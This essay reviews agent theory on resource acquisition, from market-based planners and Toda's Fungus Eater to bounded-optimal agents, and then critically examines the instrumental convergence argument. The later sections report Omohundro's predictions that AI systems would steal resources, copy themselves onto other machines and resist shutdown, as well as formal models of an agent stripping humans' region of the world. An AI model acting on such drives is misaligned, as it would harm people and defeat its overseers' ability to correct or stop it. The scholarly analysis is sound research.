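d'Inverno and Luck (1996), in *A Formal View of Social Dependence Networks*, tried to restate the theory in a formal specification language and found several problems with it. Ownership was unclear: many people can use the same printer, and a manager may be able to go first. The definition of dependence was also too broad, since an agent could count as dependent on another because one possible plan used something the other owned. They suggested that real dependence exists only if every plan requires the other's help. Their most memorable objection was that a pocket calculator has all it needs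 to add numbers and is therefore autonomous by this definition. They thought autonomy should involve generating one's own goals.

Rosaria Conte and Castelfranchi held a similar view. *Bounded autonomy* (2007), a blog post that draws on their 1995 book, explains that an autonomous agent must be able to generate new goals as means to its existing ones, and that an agent depends on a resource when it needs that resource for an action that serves one of its goals. Together, these ideas come close to deriving resource acquisition from goal-directedness. For example, if an agent wants to read a locked document and needs a password to open it, getting the password becomes a new goal, even if the agent was never given a separate desire for passwords.

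This is still plan-specific acquisition, because the definitions give me no reason to collect passwords for documents I may never read. Someone could extend the theory by arguing that an agent with many future goals should gather resources now to avoid depending on others later. That would be a small extension, but it requires the agent to care about its future dependence, and Sichman and Demazeau's mechanism calculates dependence for one goal at a time.

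### Programs that bid for processor time

In market-based systems, programs competed for resources. Mark Miller and Eric Drexler proposed computational markets in 1988, and in the 1992 Spawn system, programs bid for idle processor time on a network of workstations. *A Reasoning Economy for Planning and Replanning* (Doyle 1994) describes another example, RECON, intended for large activities such as military operations. Plans for these activities keep going wrong, and each repair competes for computing time as well as for fuel and aircraft. Doyle thought prices could reallocate these resources better than central authorities, which he considered too slow.

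RECON represents tasks and goals as consumers, each with an initial endowment of goods. It represents the methods for achieving them as producers, which turn computation and other inputs into results. Both place bids, and the system adjusts prices until supply roughly matches demand. A consumer with endowment $e$, facing prices $p$, looks for the bundle of goods $x$ that it most prefers among those it can afford:

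$$\max_x\ u(x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad p \cdot x \le p \cdot e.$$

If a task starts with 10 seconds of processor time and 20 units of fuel, and each second trades for two units of fuel, its endowment is worth 40 units of fuel. It could trade 5 seconds for 10 units of fuel, but the total would still be worth 40. The task can get more of a particular resource without increasing the total value of its resources.

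The budget is again fixed, though it now limits total value and not the amount of each resource. It stays fixed partly because the market mechanism assumes that no participant can move prices by its own actions. Doyle admitted that this assumption was false in many small markets, though he had not yet seen that cause trouble. A participant that could move prices, and took this into account, could make its endowment worth more.

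The designer supplied the endowment and preferences behind each consumer's bids, while the producers' bids came from formulas relating inputs to outputs. Programs in RECON bid for computation because that is how the system runs every program.

The early version let a program take more computation than it had bid for. In the simplest arrangement, the system picked the producer that had bid for the most computation and let it run uninterrupted for any length of time, possibly forever. The system charged for the time afterwards, and a "fairly manual" process removed bankrupt consumers. Doyle saw this as a defect, and his student Nathaniel Bogan was working on better auctions and bankruptcy rules. As with Telescript, the designers regarded excessive resource use as a problem for the host system to prevent.

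RECON anticipates the later argument in one respect. Doyle noted that a task with consequences for many others could become more important than tasks that mattered a great deal in themselves. He compared this to using a vehicle to carry disinfectant to a hospital when it could have carried wounded people. Similarly, a fast local database is valuable because it speeds up many other computations. Bostrom and Omohundro later made much the same point about money and computing power. In RECON, however, prices reflect this general usefulness by combining the demands of many separate tasks, so no single program has to work out that a database would help with almost any task it might take on.

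### Fungus for the sake of ore

The work closest to Omohundro's argument dates from the early 1960s, when the Japanese psychologist Masanao Toda proposed studying an imaginary robot that collects uranium ore on a distant planet. The robot lives on a fungus that grows there. Every activity, including thinking, uses energy, and the robot dies if its store of fungus runs out. Toda wanted psychologists to study complete creatures of this kind instead of isolated abilities such as memorising nonsense syllables. This "Fungus Eater" later inspired roboticists, including Pfeifer.

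Wawerla (2010), in *Task-Switching for Self-Sufficient Robots*, explains that Toda gave ore an absolute utility but gave fungus only an "induced utility", because having fungus lets the robot go on to collect ore. Eating is therefore an instrumental goal in the full sense. The Fungus Eater has reason to seek fungus because its goal is to collect ore and it cannot do so when its fungus store is empty, whereas the Brussels robots sought energy because their designers had built in a motivation to charge.

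Toda's robot even has reason to accumulate. Wawerla points out that it has unlimited storage, so it could sensibly gather all the fungus before turning to the ore. It also loses nothing by waiting, since a kilogram of ore is worth as much tomorrow as today. With little storage, it would have to go back and forth between the two, and if its owner were impatient, it would have to bring back some ore before it had finished stocking up on fungus. Pfeifer added time pressure in 1994 by having the robot face unemployment if it collected ore too slowly.

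So goal-directedness alone was not enough even here. Toda also had to specify that more ore is always better, that all activity uses energy, and that the robot can find and store fungus. He sketched ways for the robot to decide what to do, but none that an engineer could implement. Pfeifer's simulated Fungus Eater did have a working method, but it was a fixed rule written by a designer who had already worked out what fungus was for. The rule compared the robot's energy level with its rate of collecting ore, and this determined whether the robot pursued fungus or ore.

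A simplified game that Toda published with Nakahara in 1964 shows how much a robot's need to seek food depends on its surroundings. In one version, the robot has up to 31 rounds and needs about seven more fungi to last through them. In each round it chooses to focus on fungus or uranium, but if it comes across only one of the two, it gets that one regardless of its choice. Wawerla calculates that a robot that always chose uranium would still get about six fungi on average over the full game, which is most of the food it needs.

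Wawerla's own version lets the robot skip refueling and spend its remaining energy on the job if that is worth more. A Brussels robot would respond more and more strongly to the charging station's light as its battery ran low. A Fungus Eater has no reason to look for more fungus once it has enough energy to collect all the remaining ore it will ever have a use for.

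## Resource-bounded agents and the fixed budget

Toda's imaginary robot could go out and find more fungus. Most agent theorists of the late 1980s and early 1990s instead studied how an agent should reason when it has limited time, memory and computing power but still has to act. They studied which thoughts an agent should skip, when it should stop thinking, and which program makes the best use of a given machine. Their theory is about allocating limited resources, but with one extra line of mathematics it also gives the value of an extra hour or a faster machine.

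### Plans as a way to think less

Bratman and colleagues saw a gap between two traditions. AI researchers had written programs that planned the steps to a goal, but these usually assumed that nothing else would change during planning. Decision theorists had studied how to weigh options, but they took the options as given and ignored the time that weighing takes. A real agent has to find options and weigh them while the world changes, and the longer it deliberates, the more likely its assumptions are to be out of date.

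Their solution was to let an agent's existing plans limit its later thinking. Someone who has decided to attend a meeting stops asking herself whether to go and works out how to get there in time. She rules out options that would make her miss it. Her plan can start out incomplete, because she can choose the route later, when she knows more about the traffic.

The architecture works in four steps:

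1. A means-end reasoner takes an incomplete plan and proposes ways to fill it in. An opportunity analyser proposes further options when the agent notices a change in its surroundings.
2. A compatibility filter compares each option with the agent's existing plans and normally discards any that clash with them.
3. A filter override looks for problems and opportunities important enough to reopen a plan. An option that clashes with a plan still gets through if it triggers the override.
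4. A deliberation process weighs the remaining options, and those it selects become part of the agent's plans.

The filter saves effort only if it takes much less computation than deliberation. Bratman and colleagues suggested that it might check only whether two activities overlap in time and place, which a computer can often do quickly. They accepted that a fast filter might be "leaky", letting through some options that clash, or "clogged", blocking some that do not.

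Their example is Rosie, a robot that repairs computer equipment. Rosie sets out to fix a faulty video display and brings a replacement picture tube, assuming the old one has burnt out. The example has six versions, and in each one Rosie finds something unexpected on arrival.

| What Rosie finds | What Rosie does | Was that the right amount of thinking? |
|---|---|---|
| The contrast is turned off | Reconsiders, and turns it up | Yes, because this is far cheaper than a new tube |
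| The old tube is repairable, and repair is slightly better | Reconsiders, and repairs it | No, because the thinking cost more than it gained |
| The old tube is repairable but likely to fail again soon | Reconsiders, and replaces it anyway | No, because the thinking changed nothing |
| There is a spare tube, worse than the one Rosie brought | Keeps to its plan | Yes |
| There is a slightly better spare, and comparing them is easy | Keeps to its plan | No, because Rosie missed a cheap improvement |
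| There is a slightly better spare, but comparing them would hold up important work | Keeps to its plan | Yes |

In the last version of the example, Rosie installs the worse of two available tubes, but Bratman and colleagues say this doesn't count against Rosie's design. They call an agent "cautious" when it reconsiders a plan because of an option that clashes with it, and "bold" when it does not. No design can get this right every time. To reconsider only when doing so would lead to a worthwhile change, an agent would have to know the result in advance, and it could then skip the deliberation and adopt the new option.

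The designer therefore has to settle for a policy that works well on average. If tubes are expensive, Rosie should probably reconsider whenever a cheaper repair turns up, even though this sometimes wastes time. Bratman and colleagues add that an agent might eventually adjust its own override, making it less sensitive after too much fruitless deliberation and more sensitive after too many missed opportunities. The agent would then be managing its own reasoning, but only by redistributing the time it already had.

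This architecture allows an agent to acquire resources. If Rosie can notice a spare tube, it could presumably notice a spare computer. But the filter makes general accumulation less likely, because accumulating resources usually interrupts work the agent has already planned. Suppose the document-processing agent has planned to spend the next 20 hours processing documents. Fetching a second machine would take up the same 20 hours, so the filter would discard the idea before the agent compared the benefits. The agent would consider it only if the designer had made the override sensitive to offers of machines.

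### How firmly an agent should keep to a plan

In *BDI Agents*, Rao and Georgeff developed this approach into a logic and a set of working systems. A BDI agent's beliefs are its information about the world, its desires are its objectives, and its intentions are the course of action it has currently chosen.

They explain the need for intentions by asking what an agent should do if the world changes after it has made a choice. Under classical decision theory, it must choose again. An ordinary computer program runs to the end without reassessing. Choosing again takes time, and the world may change again in the meantime. But an agent that carries on regardless may be pursuing something that is no longer possible. If the agent stores its current choice as an intention, it can keep to it for a while and reconsider only when something important happens.

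Rao and Georgeff describe three levels of commitment. A blindly committed agent refuses any change to its beliefs or desires that would conflict with its commitments. A single-minded agent will change its beliefs and drop a commitment accordingly. An open-minded agent will also drop a commitment because its desires have changed. They leave the choice to the system's designer, since different applications need different levels.

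Their main application was OASIS, an air-traffic management system then on trial at Sydney airport. It ran up to 70 or 80 agents at once, including one for each arriving aircraft and a "sequencer" that decided the order of landing. The sequencer was single-minded, meaning that it kept to its sequence until all the aircraft had landed or it no longer believed that the next one could meet its assigned time. A change in the wind did not make it start again, although classical decision theory would have required a complete recalculation.

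OASIS saved fuel as well as computing time. An aircraft can arrive on time in many ways, such as by flying low at full speed, but the aircraft agents' plans included only the most fuel-efficient trajectories. The designers had thus made part of the decision about fuel before any agent started running. They also treated computation as given. Rao and Georgeff wanted a method of choosing actions that would achieve the system's objectives "given the computational resources available to the system", and they describe no choices about getting more of those resources.

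### Tileworld and the cost of reconsidering

How often an agent should reconsider is partly an empirical question. To study it, Pollack and Ringuette (1990), in *Introducing The Tileworld*, built a simulated robot and world. Tileworld is a grid containing tiles, obstacles and holes. The robot scores points by pushing tiles into holes, but holes appear and disappear, so a hole may be gone by the time the robot reaches it. The experimenter can change both how the robot reasons and how the world behaves. According to Wooldridge and Jennings, researchers used Tileworld to evaluate the architecture of Bratman and colleagues, by then called IRMA (Intelligent Resource-bounded Machine Architecture).

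Kinny and Georgeff (1991), in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, used a simpler version in which the robot only had to reach the holes. They varied how fast the world changed and how many steps the robot took before reconsidering its plan. The boldest robots finished each plan before making another, and the most cautious reconsidered after every step. They measured success by the share of available points a robot scored.

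Every kind of robot did worse as the world changed faster. Bold robots did better in slow worlds, where cautious ones wasted time checking plans that were still good. In fast worlds, cautious robots could do better, because a bold robot would keep heading for a hole that no longer existed, but they had this advantage only when planning took little time. Robots also benefited from reconsidering their plans in response to particular events, such as the disappearance of their target hole, as well as at regular intervals.

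A rough calculation shows why the best interval depends on both the world and the cost of planning. Suppose that a robot reconsiders every $k$ steps, that each reconsideration takes as long as $d$ steps, and that there is a small chance $s$ at each step that a change in the world will ruin the plan. The share of its time that the robot loses is about

$$\frac{d}{k} + \frac{sk}{2}.$$

The first term is time spent reconsidering. The second is time spent following a ruined plan, which on average goes wrong halfway between one check and the next. The total is smallest when

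$$k = \sqrt{\frac{2d}{s}}, \quad \text{and it is then equal to} \quad \sqrt{2ds}.$$

If reconsidering takes one step and changes in the world ruin a plan about once every 200 steps, the robot should reconsider every 20 steps, and it loses about 10% of its time. If the world changes four times as fast, the robot should reconsider every 10 steps, and it loses about 20%. The robot should therefore reconsider more often in a faster world, though not in proportion to the speed, and doing so offsets only part of the extra loss.

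If a faster computer let the robot plan four times as quickly, its losses in the faster world would fall from 20% back to 10%. More computing power would therefore help the robot, and would help most where the world changed fastest. But the robot can't acquire a better processor anywhere on the grid. The experimenter sets its planning speed, so it can only choose how often to plan.

### Deciding whether to think further

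Other researchers tried to put a value on individual computations. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald proposed that an agent should treat thinking as a kind of action, with benefits and costs of its own. As *Learning to select computations* (2017) explains, they defined the value of a computation as the improvement it is expected to bring to the agent's decision, minus the cost of computing. The full definition allows for any further computations that the agent may go on to perform. If the agent will perform just one, $c$, before acting, the value is

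$$\text{VOC}(c) = E\left[\max_a U_c(a)\right] - \max_a U(a) - \text{cost}(c).$$

Here $U(a)$ is the agent's current estimate of how good action $a$ is, $U_c(a)$ is its estimate after the computation, and $E$ is the average over the computation's possible results. If the computation could not change which action looks best, its benefit is zero and the agent should skip it.

Suppose the document-processing agent has a 10-hour shift. Its usual method handles 10 documents an hour, so it expects to finish 100. A new method might handle 13 an hour or only 5, with equal probability. That averages 9 an hour, so without further thought the agent should keep to the usual method. A test would reveal how fast the new method is. If the test took no time, the agent would finish either 130 documents or 100, with equal probability, for an average of 115. The test is therefore worth up to 15 documents.

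If the test occupies the machine for an hour, however, the agent loses an hour's work, which is 13 or 10 documents depending on the test's result. The average loss is 11.5 documents, so the value of the computation is 15 − 11.5 = 3.5, and the agent should run the test. With a two-hour test, the agent would lose 23 documents and the value would be −8, so it should skip the test.

Thinking takes resources away from acting because both use the same machine. Sezener (2018), in *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning*, makes the more general point that computations and external actions might draw on the same resources, such as time and energy, so an agent has to decide when to do which. The agent in the example needs to know what an hour is worth only so that it can divide up the hours it has.

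Deciding what to compute also takes time, so Horvitz and Breese (1990), in *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning*, studied how an agent should divide its resources between solving a problem and reasoning about how to solve it. Even dividing a fixed amount of time between several problems can be hard. Conitzer and Sandholm (2003), in *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems*, proved that this task is NP-complete when the agent has a separate algorithm for each problem and each algorithm gives better answers the longer it runs. No known method solves NP-complete problems quickly in every case.

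### The best program for a given machine

Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, proposed avoiding this regress by having the designer look for the best program that a particular machine can run. They noted that a chess program might choose the right move but take $10^{50}$ times too long to find it. Requiring a program to choose the best computations does not solve the problem, because choosing them may be harder than choosing the move.

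In their notation, $M$ is the machine, $\mathcal{L}_M$ is the set of all programs that can run on it, and $\mathbf{E}$ is the set of environments the agent might face. $V(l, M, \mathbf{E})$ is the average value of the results when program $l$ runs on $M$ in those environments. An agent is bounded-optimal if its program is

$$l_{\text{opt}} = \operatorname*{argmax}_{l \in \mathcal{L}_M} V(l, M, \mathbf{E}),$$

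that is, the program with the highest value among those that $M$ can run. Such a program always exists, since a machine with a finite memory can hold only finitely many programs. Someone may find it very hard to identify the best chess program for a computer with eight megabytes of memory, but at least one program must be the best.

The search is over programs, and $M$ stays the same throughout. Russell and Subramanian define a machine as "a fixed interpreter" that takes the program, its internal state and what the agent perceives, and produces a new internal state and an action. The action then changes the environment:

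$$X_{t+1} = f_e(A_t, X_t),$$

where $X_t$ is the state of the environment at time $t$, $A_t$ is the agent's action and $f_e$ is the rule by which the environment changes. The environment and the agent's internal state both change over time, but $M$ has no time subscript. It is a parameter of the problem, and no action alters it.

One of their examples shows how much this parameter matters. An agent has three procedures for choosing an action, which take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and produce actions worth 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. A deadline is equally likely to arrive at any moment in the next 10 seconds, and the agent then takes the best action it has found. If it runs the procedures in order, it finishes the first after 2 seconds and the second after 7, and never has time to finish the third. The average value is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25, and no other program built from these procedures does better.

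If the machine were twice as fast, the same procedures would take 1, 2.5 and 3.5 seconds. The agent could run only the longest one, which would finish before the deadline 65% of the time, for an average value of 0.65 × 0.7 = 0.455. Doubling the machine's speed would almost double the value of the best program and change which program is best.

Russell and Subramanian knew that faster machines help. They write $kM$ for a machine like $M$ but $k$ times faster, or with $k$ times more memory, and use it to define a weaker standard. Under this standard, a program is good enough if it would match the best programs when run on a sufficiently fast machine. In one example, a program that can handle many kinds of time pressure needs a machine four times as fast to do at least as well as the best specialised program at every moment. But the theorist makes this comparison, and the program has no way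 to move from $M$ to $4M$.

Their automated mail sorter has to read the address on each letter before the next one arrives. When about six letters arrived each minute, running a well-chosen sequence of procedures was about 7% better than running the best single procedure. They point out that a designer can get this improvement "with no extra computational resources".

A bounded-optimal agent can still seek computing power. The definition fixes the machine that runs the agent's program, but it places few restrictions on the environment, which could include other computers. An agent might send a calculation to a rented server and receive the answer as input. It would then have more computation available, even though $M$ had not changed. If renting the server improved the results enough, the bounded-optimal program would rent it. The mail sorter cannot do this because its environment consists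 of letters and bins, and its only actions are to send each letter to a bin or reject it.

### What one more hour is worth

The theory of fixed budgets does not describe agents as wanting more, but it is easy to calculate how much they would gain from having more. Economists and mathematicians call this quantity a shadow price. It is the amount by which the best achievable result would improve if the limit on a resource were relaxed by one unit. The problem of a fixed budget $R$, with its best achievable result $V^*(R)$, is

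$$V^*(R) = \max_p \{\, V(p) : r(p) \le R \,\},$$

where $V(p)$ is again the value of plan $p$ and $r(p)$ what it needs. The shadow price of one more unit is then

$$\lambda(R) = V^*(R+1) - V^*(R).$$

For a resource that comes in continuous amounts, $\lambda$ is the slope of $V^*$.

Suppose the document-processing agent has 60 machine-hours and processes 10 documents an hour. Its owner wants as many documents processed as possible. It can process at most 600. With 61 hours it could process 610, so the shadow price of a machine-hour is 10 documents. If somebody offered the agent another hour in exchange for fewer than 10 documents, it would do better to accept.

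Now suppose the owner wants only 300 documents. The agent finishes them in 30 hours and leaves the machine idle for the other 30. A 61st hour would add nothing, so its shadow price is zero. The goal is satiable, but that alone does not make the shadow price zero. If the agent had only 20 hours, it could process only 200 of the 300 documents, and another hour would again be worth 10.

A resource can also have a shadow price of zero because another resource is in short supply. If the agent has 60 hours and enough disk space for 1,000 processed documents, more disk space is worthless to it, even if its owner wants as many documents as possible, because filling the space it has would take 100 hours. Whether an agent would benefit from "more resources" therefore depends on which resource is added, how much of everything the agent already has, and how much of its goal remains.

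A positive shadow price means that the agent would do better with more of the resource, but it does not by itself make the agent try to get more. A language-model agent with a fixed allowance of tokens (the pieces of text it can process) might do better work with a larger allowance even if it has no way to ask for one. The same is true of a program in RECON with a fixed endowment.

### Adding an action that raises the budget

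As with the second machine, the agent can choose to acquire resources once the theorist adds a suitable action. Suppose the agent with 60 machine-hours can now submit a request that uses one hour and is certain to bring in five more. After one request, it has 60 − 1 + 5 = 64 hours for documents and can process 640 of them. The gain is the shadow price times the net increase in hours, 10 × 4 = 40 documents.

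An agent that maximises the number of documents will make the request, because the plan that includes it now has the highest value. The designer of a Tileworld robot could similarly add a square that speeds up the robot's planning, and the designer of one of Rao and Georgeff's agents could add a plan for obtaining another processor.

The new action does not make acquisition worthwhile for every goal. If the owner wants 620 documents, the first two extra hours are worth 10 documents each and the remaining two are worth nothing, so the request brings a gain of 20 instead of 40. If the owner wants only 300, the agent gains nothing from the request. Even where there is a gain, an agent that accepts any adequate plan, as the Softbot did, may never consider the request. If the agent had to buy a lasting piece of equipment, whether the purchase was worthwhile would also depend on how long the agent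 expected to use it.

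## The argument that most goals favour gaining resources

A request for five more machine-hours helps a document-processing agent whose owner wants as many documents as possible, and does nothing for one whose owner wants only 300. Omohundro and Bostrom thought the first situation far more common. Neither of them numbered the steps of the argument, but their conclusion that capable agents will seek resources needs four premises:

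1. The agent chooses its actions by their expected effect on its goal.
2. More resources would allow it to meet almost any goal better.
3. It can gain resources at a cost below their benefit.
4. Nothing in its goal or design counts against gaining them.

An inequality shows how these fit together. Suppose that an attempt to gain a resource succeeds with probability $q$ and that the resource would improve the agent's result by $B$. The attempt costs $C$ whether or not it succeeds, and the agent may also have a separate objection to making it, worth $D$. The agent does better by trying if

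$$qB > C + D.$$

The second premise makes $B$ positive for almost any goal, the third makes $qB$ greater than $C$, and the fourth makes $D$ zero. The first premise is necessary because the inequality can't be used to predict what an agent will do if it chooses in some other way.

The agent whose owner wants as many documents as possible loses 10 documents by making the request and gains time for 50 if the owner agrees. The request is therefore worth making if she agrees more than 20% of the time. If the agent also counted bothering her as equal to losing 25 documents, she would have to agree more than 70% of the time.

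### Omohundro's chess robot

Omohundro (2008) began by arguing that even a chess-playing robot would be dangerous without very careful design. In his talk that March, he predicted that the robot would steal resources, break into other machines to copy itself, and resist anyone who tried to turn it off.

The talk discusses resources only briefly. He argued that for almost all goals, a system can do better with more space, time, matter and free energy, and that it has no prior reason to care whom it hurts in getting them. He later shortened this to a conditional in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016): if a system's goal is to play good chess, and more resources would help it play better, then it should try to get more. This version makes the usefulness of resources a condition and omits what the system must give up to get them. A robot that had to give up years of chess to get a slightly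 faster processor would meet both conditions but still do better without the processor.

He spent much longer on the first premise. He relied on expected utility theory, in which an agent gives each possible outcome a number and chooses the action whose outcomes have the highest average, weighted by probability. He argued that an agent that behaves differently can lose resources and get nothing for them. His example is someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis, and who therefore travels in circles without ending up better off. Competitors would exploit such a weakness. A system that could rewrite itself would look for its own weaknesses and remove them, if doing so did not take too many resources.

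Omohundro called the resulting behaviours "drives", which he defined as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". Steels and McFarland had to build the motivation to charge into the Brussels robots, whereas on Omohundro's account the tendency to gain resources appears without anyone adding it.

In 2013 Omohundro listed trade, manipulation, theft, domination and murder as ways to get resources that others already have, in addition to exploring for unclaimed ones. He also expected systems to make better use of what they had, as the chess robot would by improving its search algorithms. This may be easier than acquiring more. If the document-processing agent could make its program run twice as fast, it would gain as much as it would from a second machine, and might then leave that machine alone.

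### Bostrom's qualifications

Bostrom argued more cautiously that attaining certain instrumental values would raise the chance of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He thought the likelihood rose with intelligence, because a more intelligent agent is more likely to notice what would be useful.

He considered the objection that people accumulate wealth largely for status, so a superintelligence (an agent far more capable than any human) with no society to impress might stop at some modest level. He rejected it because the value of resources depends on what the agent can do with them. An agent with advanced technology could turn matter and energy into faster computers, backup systems or defences, which would serve almost any goal. Gaining resources would also become easier, because once the agent could build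 a spacecraft that copies itself, it could colonise much of the universe with a single successful launch. Even an agent that cared only about its home planet could use distant resources to protect it or to calculate how best to run it.

Bostrom then restricted the claim. Agents that can't easily gather resources, or turn them into something useful, may often find that acquiring more isn't worth the effort. The same may hold for an agent with rivals of similar ability, particularly if it starts late and everything within reach is already taken. His firmest predictions therefore concern a superintelligence with no serious rivals and very advanced technology. A document-processing agent on a company's server is much closer to the possible exceptions than to that superintelligence.

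### A world divided into regions

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, turned the argument into a mathematical model. They wanted to know whether a powerful agent would leave alone a part of the world that it cared nothing about, such as the part where humans live. The model divides the world into $n$ regions, and each step of time goes as follows:

1. The agent divides its resources among the regions, and may keep some back.
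2. It takes an action in every region. The resources it has put into a region determine which actions it can take there, though it can always halt, which needs none.
3. Each region changes state and returns a set of resources, which may be larger or smaller than the set that went in.
4. The agent adds what comes back to what it kept, and the next step begins.

When the agent has halted everywhere, the model scores the final state of the world by adding up the regions:

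$$U(s) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} U_i(s_i).$$

Here $s_i$ is the final state of region $i$ and $U_i$ is how much the agent values that state. The agent follows whichever possible strategy gives the highest total. If $U_i$ is the same for every state, the agent is indifferent to region $i$, and anything it does there is purely instrumental.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a series of actions in one region a "cheap lunch" if every action returns at least the resources it used and at least one action returns something new. A "free lunch" is a cheap lunch that needs no resources to start. Their example of a cheap lunch is solar panels, which eventually return the energy used to make them. The formal definition is stricter than the example, because it requires every action to return what it used, and a half-built solar panel has returned nothing.

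The first theorem concerns an agent that is indifferent to a region and has a best strategy that leaves enough resources spare for a cheap lunch there. At least one of this agent's best strategies then takes resources from the region. The proof adds the cheap lunch to the original strategy. Nothing changes in the other regions, and the agent doesn't mind what happens in this one, so its total utility stays the same. The result is weak because the agent might just as well choose a best strategy that leaves the region alone.

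The second theorem is stronger. Let $u$ be the best total the agent can get from all the other regions without taking anything from this one. Suppose a cheap lunch in this region would supply what the agent needs for some plan elsewhere that is worth more than $u$. Then every best strategy takes resources from this region, because any strategy that doesn't can reach at most $u$.

The third theorem allows the agent to care somewhat about the region. Let $\Delta$ be the difference in value to the agent between the region's best and worst states. The conclusion still holds if the plan elsewhere is worth more than $u + \Delta$. Suppose the agent can get 100 without the region's resources and 130 with them. It will take them if $\Delta$ is 20. If $\Delta$ is 40, the theorem does not apply, and the agent may well leave the region as it is.

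The Bit Universe is a toy example of this. Each region is a row of $m$ bits, each of which is 0, 1 or permanently disordered. The agent can burn an ordered bit, which disorders it and yields one unit of energy, and it can spend one unit to change a 0 to a 1 or a 1 to a 0. It wants as many 1s as possible, weighted by region. If it gives one region no weight but cares about all the others, and the others contain at least $m$ zeros, every best strategy burns all or all but one of the bits in the unweighted region.

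The condition about zeros matters. If that region has four bits and there are only two zeros everywhere else, burning two bits provides enough energy to turn both zeros into 1s, and the agent has no reason to burn the rest, as with the satiable goal. Caring about the region doesn't necessarily protect it. If the agent wants 1s there too, it will turn almost every bit into a 1 or burn it, whatever pattern the inhabitants would have preferred.

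Benson-Tilsen and Soares admit that their theorems will seem trivial to anyone who already finds Omohundro's argument obvious. The second theorem assumes that the region's resources make a better plan possible even after subtracting what the agent spends to get them. It therefore assumes the second and third premises rather than showing that they hold for most goals. The model also leaves out some ordinary drawbacks of gaining resources. The agent acts in every region at once, so attending to one never distracts it from another. Only the final state counts, so delay doesn't matter unless the modeller adds a deadline.

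### Agents that search only where they are told to

The first premise requires an agent that considers gaining resources. Responsible Intelligent Systems, a research project at Utrecht University, denied in *The Fantasies around "Basic AI Drives"* (2018) that chess programs could meet this requirement. It argued that a program's goal has meaning only inside the search space that its designers defined. A chess program searches only through chess moves, so it would never consider buying a computer. More computing power would only let it look at more moves.

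The post argues that it begs the question to reply that somebody could widen the search space. If people teach chess to a military drone that can already identify and kill combatants, they shouldn't be surprised when it kills its opponent.

This seems right about ordinary chess programs, and it is the same point as the one about actions a theorist leaves out of a model. But Omohundro was discussing systems that act in the world, and the post concedes that a program with a wide enough search space could find the strategies he described. The dispute is then about how wide real systems' search spaces are, which no definition can settle. Tarsney describes systems in which a user states an objective in ordinary language, a language model devises a plan, and software carries it out. Nobody lists the possible plans beforehand, so such a system could at least consider getting another computer.

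The first premise also requires the agent to choose well among the actions it considers. Omohundro expected this because exploitation would weed out agents that don't maximise expected utility, but that argument is open to doubt. Tarsney is sceptical of it, though he assumes expected-utility maximisation in his own proofs. Bostrom pointed out that an agent with inconsistent beliefs loses little if it doesn't expect to meet anyone who would exploit the inconsistency, and it saves the effort of making its beliefs consistent.

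Benson-Tilsen and Soares accept that no realistic system can maximise expected utility, but argue that a powerful system that approximates this would probably still strip a region of its resources if it could work out how. Their model cannot show when a particular limited agent would work this out. They suggest that limited agents might have additional instrumental goals, such as gaining computing power, which an agent with unlimited reasoning ability would not need.

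### Goals that gain little from resources

Exceptions to the second premise are easy to invent. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent whose only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk from the grocery store as soon as possible. Stopping to hoard resources or develop advanced technology would delay the milk. Defenders can accept such exceptions because they claim only that almost all goals benefit from gaining resources.

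Bostrom went further and argued that even a very limited goal could lead to endless resource acquisition. An agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips could make them and then use more resources to check its count. Each check would make it slightly more certain but never completely sure, so it would always have something to gain by checking again.

Bostrom added the condition that acquiring resources must have no relevant downside for the agent, and the argument depends heavily on it. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of having made a mistake, and each check halves that chance. The first check lowers it by half a percentage point, and the sixth by about 0.016 points. The agent would keep checking forever if checks had no downside, but if each one is as bad for the agent as a 0.01-point higher chance of a mistake, it stops after the sixth.

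Gallow's more general objection is that a careless definition can make the premise trivially true. If "power" means the ability to pursue one's ends effectively with no downside, then more of it is useful by definition. Birthday candles with no downside are never a disadvantage either, but nobody would conclude from this that a superintelligence will collect them.

Tarsney tried to give the premise more content. He describes an agent's position by the set of "lotteries" it can bring about, where a lottery assigns a probability to each possible final outcome. A resource that helped with every purpose would extend this set in every direction. Suppose there are three outcomes. Without the resource, the agent can bring about any lottery that gives each outcome a probability between 30% and 40%. With it, the range widens to between 20% and 60%. The agent can now make its preferred outcome more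 likely, whichever outcome that is.

Tarsney proves that any expected-utility maximiser with some preference between outcomes will choose a larger set of options over one that lies wholly inside it. It will also accept some risk to get the larger set. Suppose the agent values three outcomes at 1, 0.5 and 0. Without the resource, it can achieve an expected utility of at most 0.4 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.55. With the resource, it can reach 0.6 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.7. It would therefore try for the resource even with a 21% chance of ending up with the worst outcome instead. Tarsney uses this result to answer the charge of triviality, since a merely verbal truth would not imply that an agent will take a risk to gain a resource.

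He is more hesitant to apply the result to money, energy or computing power. He thinks treating these as useful for every goal takes quite a bit of idealisation, and real choices nearly always close off some possibilities while opening others. When neither of two positions includes everything the other offers, the agent's preference can depend entirely on its goal.

One of Tarsney's proofs shows how, using an agent that faces four possible outcomes and can have one of two abilities. The first rules out one outcome and leaves the other three equally likely. The second raises one outcome's probability to 1/2 and leaves the others at 1/6 each. An agent that dislikes only one outcome prefers the first ability, which makes it certain to be satisfied, while the second would give it a 5/6 chance. An agent that likes only one outcome prefers the second, which gives it a 1/2 chance instead of 1/3.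 Similarly, a computer owner who mainly fears losing her documents would want a backup disk, while one who mainly wants to produce more of them would want a faster processor. Tarsney proves that no ranking of positions by power can cover every such pair and still predict what agents with unknown goals will choose.

He thinks the argument is more useful for predicting the behaviour of agents with a good chance of near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near-certainty. Agents with most goals would find such power attractive. He expects the argument to be relatively uninformative in a world with many competing agents, where none can get close to that power.

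Sharadin points out in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that the argument first needs an account of what it is to "promote" a goal. Bostrom's formulation is about the chance of realising a goal, but many goals can be achieved to different degrees. An unreliable second machine might raise the average number of documents finished while lowering the chance of finishing at least 500. Whether the machine helps depends on which of these the agent is trying to increase.

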